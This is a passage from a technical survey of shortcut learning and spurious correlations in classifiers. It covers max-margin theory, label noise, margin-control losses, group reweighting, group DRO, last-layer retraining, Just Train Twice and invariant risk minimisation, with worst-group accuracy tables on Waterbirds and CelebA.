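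The same rough sum doesn't explain the experiment's result. With about 100 exceptions and 300 inputs, it gives $0.01+4\times100/300\approx1.34$, which is more than the total for the core rule, so shortcut plus memorisation can't be the max-margin classifier. A mixture of all three kinds of input may have a smaller total, or the weights may still have been far from their final direction after 50,000 passes. When the researchers used 200 inputs instead of 300, the trained classifier still gave the shortcut some weight but scored 100% on the test data.

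Memorisation also explains why the max-margin account is compatible with results from simpler settings. A classifier with two inputs has no noise it can use to memorise examples. The linear networks that showed comparatively little shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments were similarly limited, because their 100 inputs were all combinations of two underlying values. The two classes also overlapped, so no weights could separate the training data and there was no max-margin classifier to approach.

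### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues had described the same preference more generally, without assuming separate noise inputs. They studied only tasks that should be easy, where the core feature always determines the label and its distribution never changes. The shortcut in these tasks takes two values and is unrelated to the core feature within each class. One task used the same two classes of digits as Colored MNIST, with one extra input as the shortcut. As the correlation between the shortcut and the label in the training data rose, a max-margin classifier did steadily worse on test data where the shortcut was always wrong.

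Nagarajan and colleagues base their explanation on an observation about real images. The norm that a classifier needs to fit all its training images grows with the number of images. The researchers take this as given, though they suspect that larger samples include more of the rare, difficult images. Fitting a small minority of the images from the core inputs therefore takes a much smaller norm than fitting all of them that way. They call the gap between these two norms a geometric skew. Because of this gap, a classifier can keep its norm smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and the core inputs only for the rest.

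Let $\kappa$ be the norm needed for the minority divided by the norm needed for all the data. If the shortcut is $+1$ or $-1$, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{\kappa}\ \le\ w_s\ \le\ \frac1\kappa-1.$$

When $\kappa$ is 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut changes a margin by twice its weight, so a margin of 1 would drop to $-0.2$ or lower and the classifier would get the example wrong. When $\kappa$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and a reversal has little effect. Between these values the bounds are loose, and the lower one becomes uninformative once $\kappa$ reaches 0.25.

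Puli and colleagues object that a positive weight on the shortcut does not necessarily cause errors, because the core feature may still outweigh it, as it did in their own run with 200 inputs. Their theorem compares the two contributions directly, since accuracy on new exceptions depends on which is larger.

The second skew, which Nagarajan and colleagues call statistical, concerns the time it takes to reach the max-margin classifier. The two-input case shows it clearly, because there the max-margin classifier doesn't use the shortcut at all. Suppose that both inputs have the same scale and that the shortcut agrees with the label on a share $p$ of the examples. As in the gradient starvation calculation, the shortcut stops growing when the pushes from the majority and the minority cancel. With the loss $e^{-m}$, its contribution to the score is then

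$$u=\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The shortcut's contribution, $u$, settles at a nonzero value. Its share of the score shrinks only because the core feature's contribution keeps growing with the logarithm of the training time. With $p=95\%$, $u$ is about 1.5, while the core contribution is about 6.1 after 1,000 units of training time and about 13 after a million. Training a thousand times longer therefore reduces the ratio of shortcut to core only from 24% to 11%.

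On these four points, the core feature still determines the prediction whenever it disagrees with the shortcut, so slow convergence causes no errors by itself. But it leaves a smaller margin for other problems, such as a shortcut that is stronger at test time than in training.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect in neural networks by duplicating images. Their control dataset contained two versions of every image, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then copied the agreeing versions until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Copies add no new constraints, so the max-margin solution stays the same, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut than those trained on the control data. This happened with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

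Training longer slowly reduces the effect of a statistical skew but not of a geometric one, so the type of skew matters when deciding whether to keep training.

### Whether large models are to blame

A model is overparameterised if it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training label. Memorising the exceptions to a shortcut takes spare capacity, so large models may be more likely to keep the shortcut. The best-known evidence comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which varied the size of the model while giving each group the same total weight in the training loss.

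| | Worst-group accuracy, best small model | Worst-group accuracy, models that fit every training label |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |

The small models didn't fit all the training data. On CelebA, the best one misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. Average test accuracy improved with model size on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

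The large models lost the benefit of reweighting. Without the group weights, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so this finding is narrower than the common summary that bigger models learn more shortcuts. Reweighting stops helping because the constraints of the max-margin problem contain no weights. An example that counts sixty times in the loss has to reach the same margin of 1 as an example that counts once. Once a model can separate the data, reweighted training and ordinary ERM therefore move towards the same classifier. Removing majority examples does change the constraints, and in the experiments large models then did better than small ones.

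Sagawa and colleagues explain which features a large model uses by counting the examples it must memorise. In their theory the core feature is noisy, so a classifier that relies on it has to memorise a fixed fraction of the whole training set, while one that relies on a clean shortcut has to memorise only the minority. A classifier's squared norm grows with the number of examples it memorises, so relying on the shortcut gives a smaller norm when the minority is small. In simulations with 3,000 examples, making the model larger no longer hurt the worst group when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the shortcut with noise.

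Puli and colleagues dispute that overparameterisation is necessary. They trained a linear classifier with 300 weights on 1,000 examples, but their core feature predicted the label perfectly, so there was nothing to memorise. They also prove that the effect can occur with fewer weights than examples, but the constants are so large that the proof covers even one exception only when there are over 100 million examples. The case with 10 exceptions shows the effect at a realistic size, with 3,002 weights and 10,000 examples. Memorising the 10 exceptions requires only enough noise inputs to isolate them, however many other examples there are.

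The risk therefore depends on how easily the model can fit the exceptions individually, so its size relative to its training set is the wrong thing to check. A large model can usually fit them easily, but a modest model may too if its training data contain few exceptions, even when it has fewer weights than examples. Size may also matter for another reason, because Bombari and Mondelli, who study ordinary ERM, trace some of a large network's reliance on shortcuts to an implicit ridge penalty.

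### Mislabelled examples

Wrong labels give even a perfect core feature something to memorise. Qiao and Low use this to explain why noise makes ERM's reliance on the shortcut worse. Suppose that the shortcut agrees with the true label on a share $p$ of $n$ examples, and that annotators then flip a share $r$ of the labels at random. The core rule has to memorise the flipped examples, $nr$ in total. The shortcut rule has to memorise every example where the shortcut disagrees with the recorded label:

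$$n\big[(1-p)(1-r)+pr\big].$$

Subtracting gives the number of examples that the core rule saves, $n(1-p)(1-2r)$.

With 1,000 examples and 99% agreement, the core rule memorises nothing when the labels are clean, and the shortcut rule memorises 10 examples. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the numbers are 250 and 255. The core rule's advantage has halved, from 10 examples to 5. If using the core feature itself takes a larger norm than using the shortcut, a smaller advantage may no longer make up the difference. Qiao and Low's theorem gives the condition for the shortcut rule to have the smaller norm,

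$$\|w_c\|^2-\|w_s\|^2\ \ge\ C\,n(1-p)(1-2r),$$

where $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the core and shortcut weights of the two rules and $C$ is the average cost of memorising an example.

Qiao and Low's simulation used these numbers, with 3,000 noise inputs. With clean labels, the classifier was almost perfect on the minority groups, and the shortcut rule had the larger norm. The earlier example also had 10 exceptions and 3,000 noise inputs, but its shortcut rule had the smaller norm because the shortcut was ten times larger in scale than the core feature. At equal scale, that shortcut rule would have a squared norm of at least $1+0.013$, slightly more than the core rule's. As Qiao and Low added label noise, the order of the norms reversed and minority accuracy fell.

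The evidence from real images is less direct. Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the training labels and trained an ERM variant that gave each group equal weight. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. Wrong labels also make the core feature harder to learn, so we can't tell how much of each drop came from the shortcut. Methods that resisted noise in synthetic data had no clear advantage. On the noisy Waterbirds data, the five methods scored between 56.9% and 61.9%, with ERM near the top. Qiao and Low suggest that pretraining may shorten training enough to limit memorisation, and that real shortcuts may not be much easier to learn than the core feature.

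Checking the labels of the minority examples is still a sensible precaution, because there are few of them and they are the examples on which relying on the shortcut raises the training loss.

### Making the margins even

A ridge penalty, the usual remedy for memorisation, doesn't solve this problem. Puli and colleagues tried one on their linear task with 800 inputs. The best setting raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it. They reason that limiting the norm of the weights favours a shortcut with a large scale, as in ridge regression.

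They propose changing what the loss rewards. A classifier that relies on a perfect core feature gives every example the same margin. One that relies on the shortcut tends to give larger margins to the majority than to the minority, and the max-margin problem allows this, since it only requires margins of *at least* 1. Their approach, which they call margin control or MARG-CTRL, uses losses that fall until the margin reaches a target and then rise again. The simplest to describe follows the logistic loss up to a target $u$ and mirrors it afterwards:

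$$\ell(m)=\begin{cases}\log(1+e^{-m}) & m\le u,\\[2pt] \log(1+e^{-(2u-m)}) & m>u.\end{cases}$$

A majority example whose margin has passed $u$ now pushes the shortcut's weight down.

The supporting theorem covers their linear task when there are fewer input dimensions than training examples. If a classifier gives every training example the same positive margin, then with probability 1 it puts no weight on the shortcut or the noise. The shortcut raises some margins and lowers others, so a classifier that used it would need the noise to cancel those differences exactly. It can't do this because there are fewer noise weights than random examples. Models trained with each of the four losses they tested reached 100% test accuracy on this task within 5,000 passes through the training data.

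One of the four is spectral decoupling, the output penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues argue that the original theory can't explain why the penalty works here. That theory assumes that different training examples are almost perpendicular, but two examples with the same label and shortcut value have a dot product of $10^2+1=101$ before noise is included. They attribute the penalty's success to its discouraging uneven margins.

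They also tested the losses on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". The table shows worst-group accuracy when the researchers used group labels on the validation data to choose settings, and when they had only class labels. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassified.

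| | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Validation data with group labels** | | | |
| ERM | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Four margin-control losses | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| **Validation data without group labels** | | | |
| ERM | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Four margin-control losses | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

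The second half of the table is more useful to a developer who doesn't know the groups. Every margin-control loss in that half beat ERM on every dataset. However, each average comes from only two runs, and the ERM score of 72.8% on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The losses also needed separate settings for each class, because all three datasets have far more examples of one class than the other.

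Margin-control losses outperform ERM, perhaps partly because they are easier to tune. On CelebA, ERM exceeded 60% accuracy on the worst group with only two of eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, while every margin-control loss stayed above 70% with all eight. Puli and colleagues think that combining a high learning rate with strong weight decay happens to have a similar effect, because it keeps ERM's margins from growing.

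The theorem gives limited support for the image and text results because those networks had more weights than training examples. A model of that size can use noise to make its margins uniform and still rely on the shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that uniform margins do not determine a single classifier in this case. They also used weight decay, and the evidence that the combination works is experimental.

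The argument also depends on the core feature determining every label. CelebA doesn't quite meet this condition, since some people with blond hair are labeled "not blond", but the losses still helped, so a few wrong labels may do little harm. If the core feature is much noisier, as in Colored MNIST, the core rule gives a quarter of the training examples a negative margin, and making the margins more uniform no longer favors that rule. Uniform margins also can't resolve incomplete supervision, since a model can produce them with either feature.

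## Rebalancing the groups, known or guessed

When a few training examples contradict the shortcut, a developer can give them more weight in training. If the groups are labelled, the developer may only need to change how often training draws each example. If they aren't, the developer can train a first model and use its mistakes to guess which examples contradict the shortcut.

### Reweighting and subsampling

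Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its group. With four groups, $n$ examples in total and $n_g$ in group $g$, the usual choice is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),\qquad w_g=\frac{n}{4\,n_g}.$$

Each group then has a quarter of the total weight. On Waterbirds, an image of a waterbird on land gets a weight of 21.4, a landbird on water 6.5, a waterbird on water 1.13 and a landbird on land 0.34. Drawing images from the rare groups more often has the same effect on average. In 4,795 draws, each image of a waterbird on land would appear about 21 times.

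Subsampling discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. This keeps 4 × 56 = 224 images in Waterbirds, or 4.7% of the training set, and 5,548 in CelebA, or 3.4%. With either method, the background no longer helps predict the label, because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

Balancing the groups works surprisingly well, even when it means discarding 95% of the data. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared balancing with more complicated methods on four datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, with five runs of each, and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last column of the table shows the average over the four datasets when they chose by average validation accuracy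 instead, which requires no group labels. Group DRO and Just Train Twice are explained below.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, tuned without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting classes | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
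| Subsampling classes | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Among the three methods that train with group labels, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that it leads there because negation words help the classifier in only a small proportion of cases. About 7% of the training pairs contain such a word.

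ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of settings, since every method lost at least 10 points on average when the researchers tuned it without group labels. Subsampling groups lost the least and was also the fastest, taking 5 minutes per pass through its reduced data, compared with 39 minutes for group DRO.

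Balancing the classes requires only the ordinary labels. In CelebA, blond people make up 15% of the training images, so giving both classes equal weight raises blond men's share of the total weight from 0.9% to 2.9%. But women still make up 94% of the blond class, so gender remains a useful shortcut for predicting hair color.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared reweighting and subsampling on a synthetic task with 1,200 noise inputs and a shortcut four times as large in scale as the core feature. Both methods reached good worst-group accuracy, but reweighting lost it if training continued for too long. The max-margin account predicts this difference, because removing examples changes the constraints on the final classifier and reweighting them does not.

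*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) includes a proof that discarding data to balance the groups lowers a max-margin classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A large group will usually contain more extreme examples than a small one, and a max-margin boundary depends on the examples closest to it.

### Minimising the largest group loss

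Giving the groups equal weight does not guarantee that the model will do equally well on all of them. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 on the four groups, and another has a loss of 0.35 on each. The first has the lower average, 0.30, so it scores better under equal weighting even though it does badly on one group.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the largest group loss instead:

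$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \ell_g(\theta),\qquad \ell_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,\in\,g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

This also limits the loss on any mixture of the groups, because a mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses and can't exceed the largest of them. If a model has a low loss on every group, its loss therefore stays low however the groups' proportions change, as long as the distribution of images within each group stays the same.

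The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and alternates between two updates. It first increases the weights of groups with large losses,

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\,\ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta\,\ell_h}},$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g\ell_g$. The table works through the first update with **invented losses**, equal starting weights and $\eta=0.1$, the value that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used. The last column shows the weights after ten updates if the losses did not change.

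| Group | Invented loss | Starting weight | After one update | After ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.092 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.184 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.612 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.112 |

For waterbirds on land, the calculation is $0.25\,e^{0.2}=0.305$, divided by the sum over all four groups, 1.086. In real training the losses change too. As the network gets better at this group, the group's loss falls and weight moves to whichever group then has the highest loss.

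This only helps if the training losses differ. A large network can memorise every training image, which brings all four losses close to zero and leaves almost nothing to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by using a ridge penalty 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA, or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

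| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same measures made ERM worse. A network that can't fit every image has to get some wrong, and errors on the rare groups raise ERM's average loss the least. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training data, while group DRO's was 97.5%. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was up to 3 points lower than ERM's. On MultiNLI, where the network was a language model, a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

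Even with a strong penalty, models generalise less well on small groups. In the group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to push the smaller group's loss lower.

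Group DRO also works poorly when one group's loss can't fall, for example because its photographs are blurred or its labels are wrong. That group keeps gaining weight, and the model may get worse on the other groups without improving on that one.

### Retraining only the last layer

Labelling the group of every training image is expensive, but last-layer retraining needs group labels only for a small separate set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced the method in 2022 as deep feature reweighting (DFR), and many later comparisons include it.

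The developer first trains the whole network by ERM, then freezes every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50. The developer subsamples a group-labelled set, usually the validation data, until the groups are equal, and fits a new linear classifier to it:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|.$$

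The penalty on the weights' absolute values, called an $\ell_1$ penalty, sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The standard version also repeats the subsampling with different random images and averages the resulting classifiers.

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, give worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA for the published version. They also ran a simpler version themselves, with one subsample per run and no $\ell_1$ penalty. With 532 balanced images, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 89.7%. On CelebA, with 728 balanced images, accuracy rose from 44.6% to 62.8%, still far below the published version's figure. They attribute part of that gap to which majority images the subsample happens to keep. Overfitting may also contribute, because a linear classifier with 2,048 weights can usually fit 728 examples perfectly.

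The success on Waterbirds shows that the frozen features already contained information about the bird. A new linear layer can't create that information, so the original last layer must have given it too little weight. But some of the information may come from pretraining, because these networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, many of them of birds, before they were trained on Waterbirds.

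The method fails if the frozen features don't represent the core feature, as can happen in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model when exceptions are too rare. It can also fail if every frozen feature mixes core and shortcut in the same proportion. Let $c$ be the evidence from the bird and $s$ the evidence from the background, and suppose that every feature is a multiple of $c+2s$:

$$\phi_j=a_j(c+2s)\quad\Rightarrow\quad w\cdot\phi=\Big(\sum_j w_ja_j\Big)(c+2s).$$

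The background counts twice as much as the bird whatever the last layer's weights are. If even one feature had a different mixture, such as $c+s$, the last layer could recover the bird, because $2(c+s)-(c+2s)=c$. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) analyses a two-layer linear network under a similar assumption. In this model, retraining the last layer moves the weight on the core feature closer to its ideal value but leaves the weight on the shortcut unchanged.

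The composition of the retraining set matters too. In *ShortcutProbe* (2025), Zheng, Ye and Zhang retrained the last layer on half of the validation data, using class labels in place of group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 90.3% on Waterbirds but only 72.2% on CelebA, probably because the two validation sets are composed differently. The Waterbirds validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. In CelebA's validation set, only 6% of the blond people are men, much as in training. A developer whose validation data resemble the training data should expect a result closer to CelebA's.

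### Using a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice needs no group labels during training. It starts by training an ordinary model for a short time and recording the set $E$ of training examples that the model gets wrong. A second model then trains on the same data with each of those examples repeated $\lambda$ times:

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\sum_{i\,\in\,E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\sum_{i\,\notin\,E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

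This assumes that the first model relies on the shortcut, so that most of its errors are exceptions to it. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this works. If the shortcut matches the label on a share $p$ of the examples, and the first model departs from the shortcut's answer on a share $\varepsilon$ of each group, then

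$$P(\text{exception}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}{\varepsilon p+(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}.$$

With $p=95\%$ and $\varepsilon=2\%$, exceptions make up 72% of the first model's errors, compared with 5% of all examples. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, the model would misclassify about 235 exceptions and 91 other images. Repeating all of these misclassified images 20 times would raise the exceptions' share of the total weight from 5% to 43%.

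The guess gets worse as the first model becomes less dependent on the shortcut. With $\varepsilon=20\%$, only 17% of the errors are exceptions. If the first model trains long enough to memorise the exceptions, they drop out of the error set. The length of the first training run therefore matters, as does $\lambda$. *NeuronTune* gives related evidence that memorised examples are a poor guide. Its method identifies units that are more active when the model is wrong than when it is right, sets them to zero and retrains the last layer. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 83.1% when the method identified these units using validation images, but 58.5% when it used training images.

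Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because the predictions of a model that follows the shortcut will also differ from the labels of mislabelled majority images. Suppose annotators randomly flip 5% of the labels in a set like Waterbirds, and the first model follows the background exactly. Its errors would be about 228 correctly labelled exceptions and 228 mislabelled majority images, and Just Train Twice would repeat both equally.

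A large $\lambda$ can then make the second model learn the wrong answer for the majority groups. If annotators mislabel a share $r$ of the images, the mislabelled majority images outweigh the correctly labelled ones when

$$\lambda r>1-r.$$

This happens once $\lambda$ exceeds 19 if 5% of labels are wrong, or 99 if 1% are wrong. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried values including 20, 50 and 100. Above the threshold, the training loss is lower when the model calls a waterbird on water a landbird. Validation data with reliable labels would expose this. A smaller $\lambda$ would avoid it but would add less weight to the exceptions.

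Group labels also matter for tuning. The published results for Just Train Twice, 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, come from models selected using group-labelled validation data. *ShortcutProbe* reports 40.6% for the same method on CelebA with models selected by their accuracy on the worst class, below the 45.6% for ERM in the same comparison. Luo and colleagues also list 40.6%, but they took it from an earlier paper, so the two figures may not be independent.

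### Inferring the groups

Garg and colleagues build their guesses about the groups into the final model, which they call a neural classification tree, whereas Just Train Twice discards its guesses after training. They first train a network to predict the two ordinary classes. They then split each class into an "easy" part that the network got right and a "hard" part that it got wrong, and train the network to predict the resulting four categories. A new output for hard landbirds, for instance, builds on the features of the earlier landbird output. At each stage, they train the new outputs alone before updating the whole network. At test time, the highest-scoring category determines the class, so the model's answer also indicates whether the image resembles the hard examples.

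The researchers can repeat the split. To decide when to stop, they sort the validation images by predicted category and use the lowest accuracy of any category in place of worst-group accuracy. They tune the other settings the same way, so the method uses no group labels for training or tuning. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA.

The inferred groups match the true ones only roughly. The hard category for blond hair included 73.3% of the blond men, while the easy one included 74.2% of the blond women. If those rates applied to the training images, the hard category could contain about 1,000 men and up to 5,900 women. Men would make up at least 15% of it, compared with 6% of the whole blond class. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that strong imbalance can dilute the hard category in this way, and that the split won't isolate the exceptions if the network finds them easy to learn.

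Their theoretical argument for separate categories is less convincing than the results, because it describes a gain that no model could fully achieve on new images. A pair of classifiers, one for the easy images and one for the hard ones, can have a lower worst-case error than any single classifier. In their example, a single classifier that uses only the core feature errs on 15.9% of images, while two classifiers that also use the background, in opposite directions, err on 1.3%. But choosing between the two for a new image requires knowing whether its background agrees with its label, and since the background is visible, knowing that would already reveal the label.

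SAGE, a method from Luo and colleagues, infers groups without using a first model's errors. It uses a pretrained image encoder to turn each training image into a list of numbers, then clusters similar images within each class. It fine-tunes an image generator to produce new pictures of each cluster, with more from the rare ones. Some of these pictures are added to the training set, and others form a balanced set for last-layer retraining. Clustering avoids treating every mislabelled image as an exception, but it assumes that images with the same shortcut end up in the same clusters. Some rare clusters may instead reflect an unusual pose or lighting.

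Most of SAGE's improvement seems to come from retraining the last layer. Adding generated images to the training set raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA only from 44.6% to 49.8%. Retraining the last layer on generated images instead raised it to as much as 82.6%. Accuracy also varied with the number of generated images per cluster. On Waterbirds, it was 84.1% with 8 images, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16, and a developer without group labels could not directly measure which number was best.

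### When the training data contain no exceptions

None of these methods can solve incomplete supervision just by rebalancing the training data. In Waterbirds-100%, two groups have no images, so their weights would be $n/0$, and subsampling to the smallest group would leave an empty dataset. Group DRO can't calculate a loss for either group. A first model that relies on the background classifies every training image correctly, so Just Train Twice has no errors to repeat. Any errors the first model does make come from hard or mislabelled images, which provide no evidence against using the background.

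Liu and colleagues likewise point out that methods that infer groups become ineffective when the test data include groups absent from training. Clustering can separate images of waterbirds on lakes from images of waterbirds on oceans, but it can't find waterbirds in forests if the training data contain none. An image generator could create those images, but it would need an instruction to change the background and keep the bird, and the labels don't contain that information.

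Last-layer retraining can still work if someone collects a small balanced set from elsewhere. For Waterbirds, the experiments used 133 images from each group. Collecting 266 images for the two missing groups would take much less work than rebuilding the training set, but retraining would work only if the frozen features already represent the birds well enough.

### Recent comparisons

The table below lists worst-group accuracies from comparisons published in 2025 and 2026, all with ResNet-50 networks. Two rows are for methods not yet described. GEORGE clusters a trained network's internal features and uses the clusters as groups, and ExMap does the same with the network's attribution maps. The second set of figures for group DRO comes from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

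| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | Luo and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | Luo and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training; validation use not stated | 78.6% | 89.0% | Park and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation, for retraining and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | Luo and colleagues |
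| Just Train Twice | Validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | Garg and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining with class labels | None | 90.3% | 72.2% | *ShortcutProbe* |
| Just Train Twice | None | 86.7% | 40.6% | *ShortcutProbe* |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% | Garg and colleagues |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | Garg and colleagues |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | Garg and colleagues |
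| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | Luo and colleagues |
| NeuronTune, using half the validation set | None | 92.5% | 87.3% | *NeuronTune* |

Many of these figures come from earlier papers, so the methods did not all have the same settings or amount of tuning. The two Waterbirds results for group DRO differ by 11 points, which is more than the gap between most of the methods. The table leaves out simple group subsampling, but the 89.1% and 85.6% that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured for it in 2021 would still be competitive.

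CelebA is the better benchmark for judging methods that use no group labels, because its validation set is as skewed as its training set. On it, the best recent methods come within two or three points of those that use group labels, while the original Just Train Twice does worse than ERM. A developer who can label the groups of a few hundred held-out images can start with last-layer retraining, which takes little compute and doesn't require guessing the groups.

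## Comparing environments to find what stays constant

A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is may still know which environment each training example came from, such as which hospital took a scan. If the shortcut's link to the label varies between environments and the core feature's link doesn't, the developer can tell the two features apart by comparing environments. ERM doesn't use this information because it pools all the data.

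### Why causes give stable predictions

*Invariant Risk Minimization*, the paper that introduced Colored MNIST, explains the reasoning with a small regression problem. A cause $X_1$ produces the target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn produces an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1).$$

The value of $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table shows the best linear weights for predicting $Y$ in each.

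| Inputs used | Weight | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | Cause | 1 | 1 |
| Effect only | Effect | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | Cause | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both | Effect | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments. ERM still uses the effect, because with $\sigma^2=10$ this cuts the average squared error from 10 to about 0.9. But if something other than $Y$ determines $X_2$ in a new environment, the ERM rule can be wrong by any amount. The regression on the cause keeps working as long as the process that produces $Y$ from $X_1$ stays the same.

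In Colored MNIST, the colour likewise depends on the label. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both training environments, while colour does so 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

Giving more weight to the environment with the higher loss, as group DRO does with groups, would not help here. In any mixture of the two environments, colour predicts the label correctly for 80% to 90% of the images, so it is still more accurate than shape. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under some regularity conditions, minimising the largest environment loss amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environment losses.

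### The objective and its practical penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. With $R^e$ as the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

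The outer problem minimises the total loss. The inner problem requires $w$ to be the best possible classifier for these features in each environment separately. If $\Phi$ keeps the colour, the best classifier gives colour more weight in the environment where colour predicts the label 90% of the time than in the one where it does so 80% of the time, so no single $w$ satisfies the constraint. If $\Phi$ discards the colour, the same $w$ is best in both environments.

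Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving the inner problem again for every candidate representation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the classifier to the number 1, which multiplies the model's output, and add a penalty:

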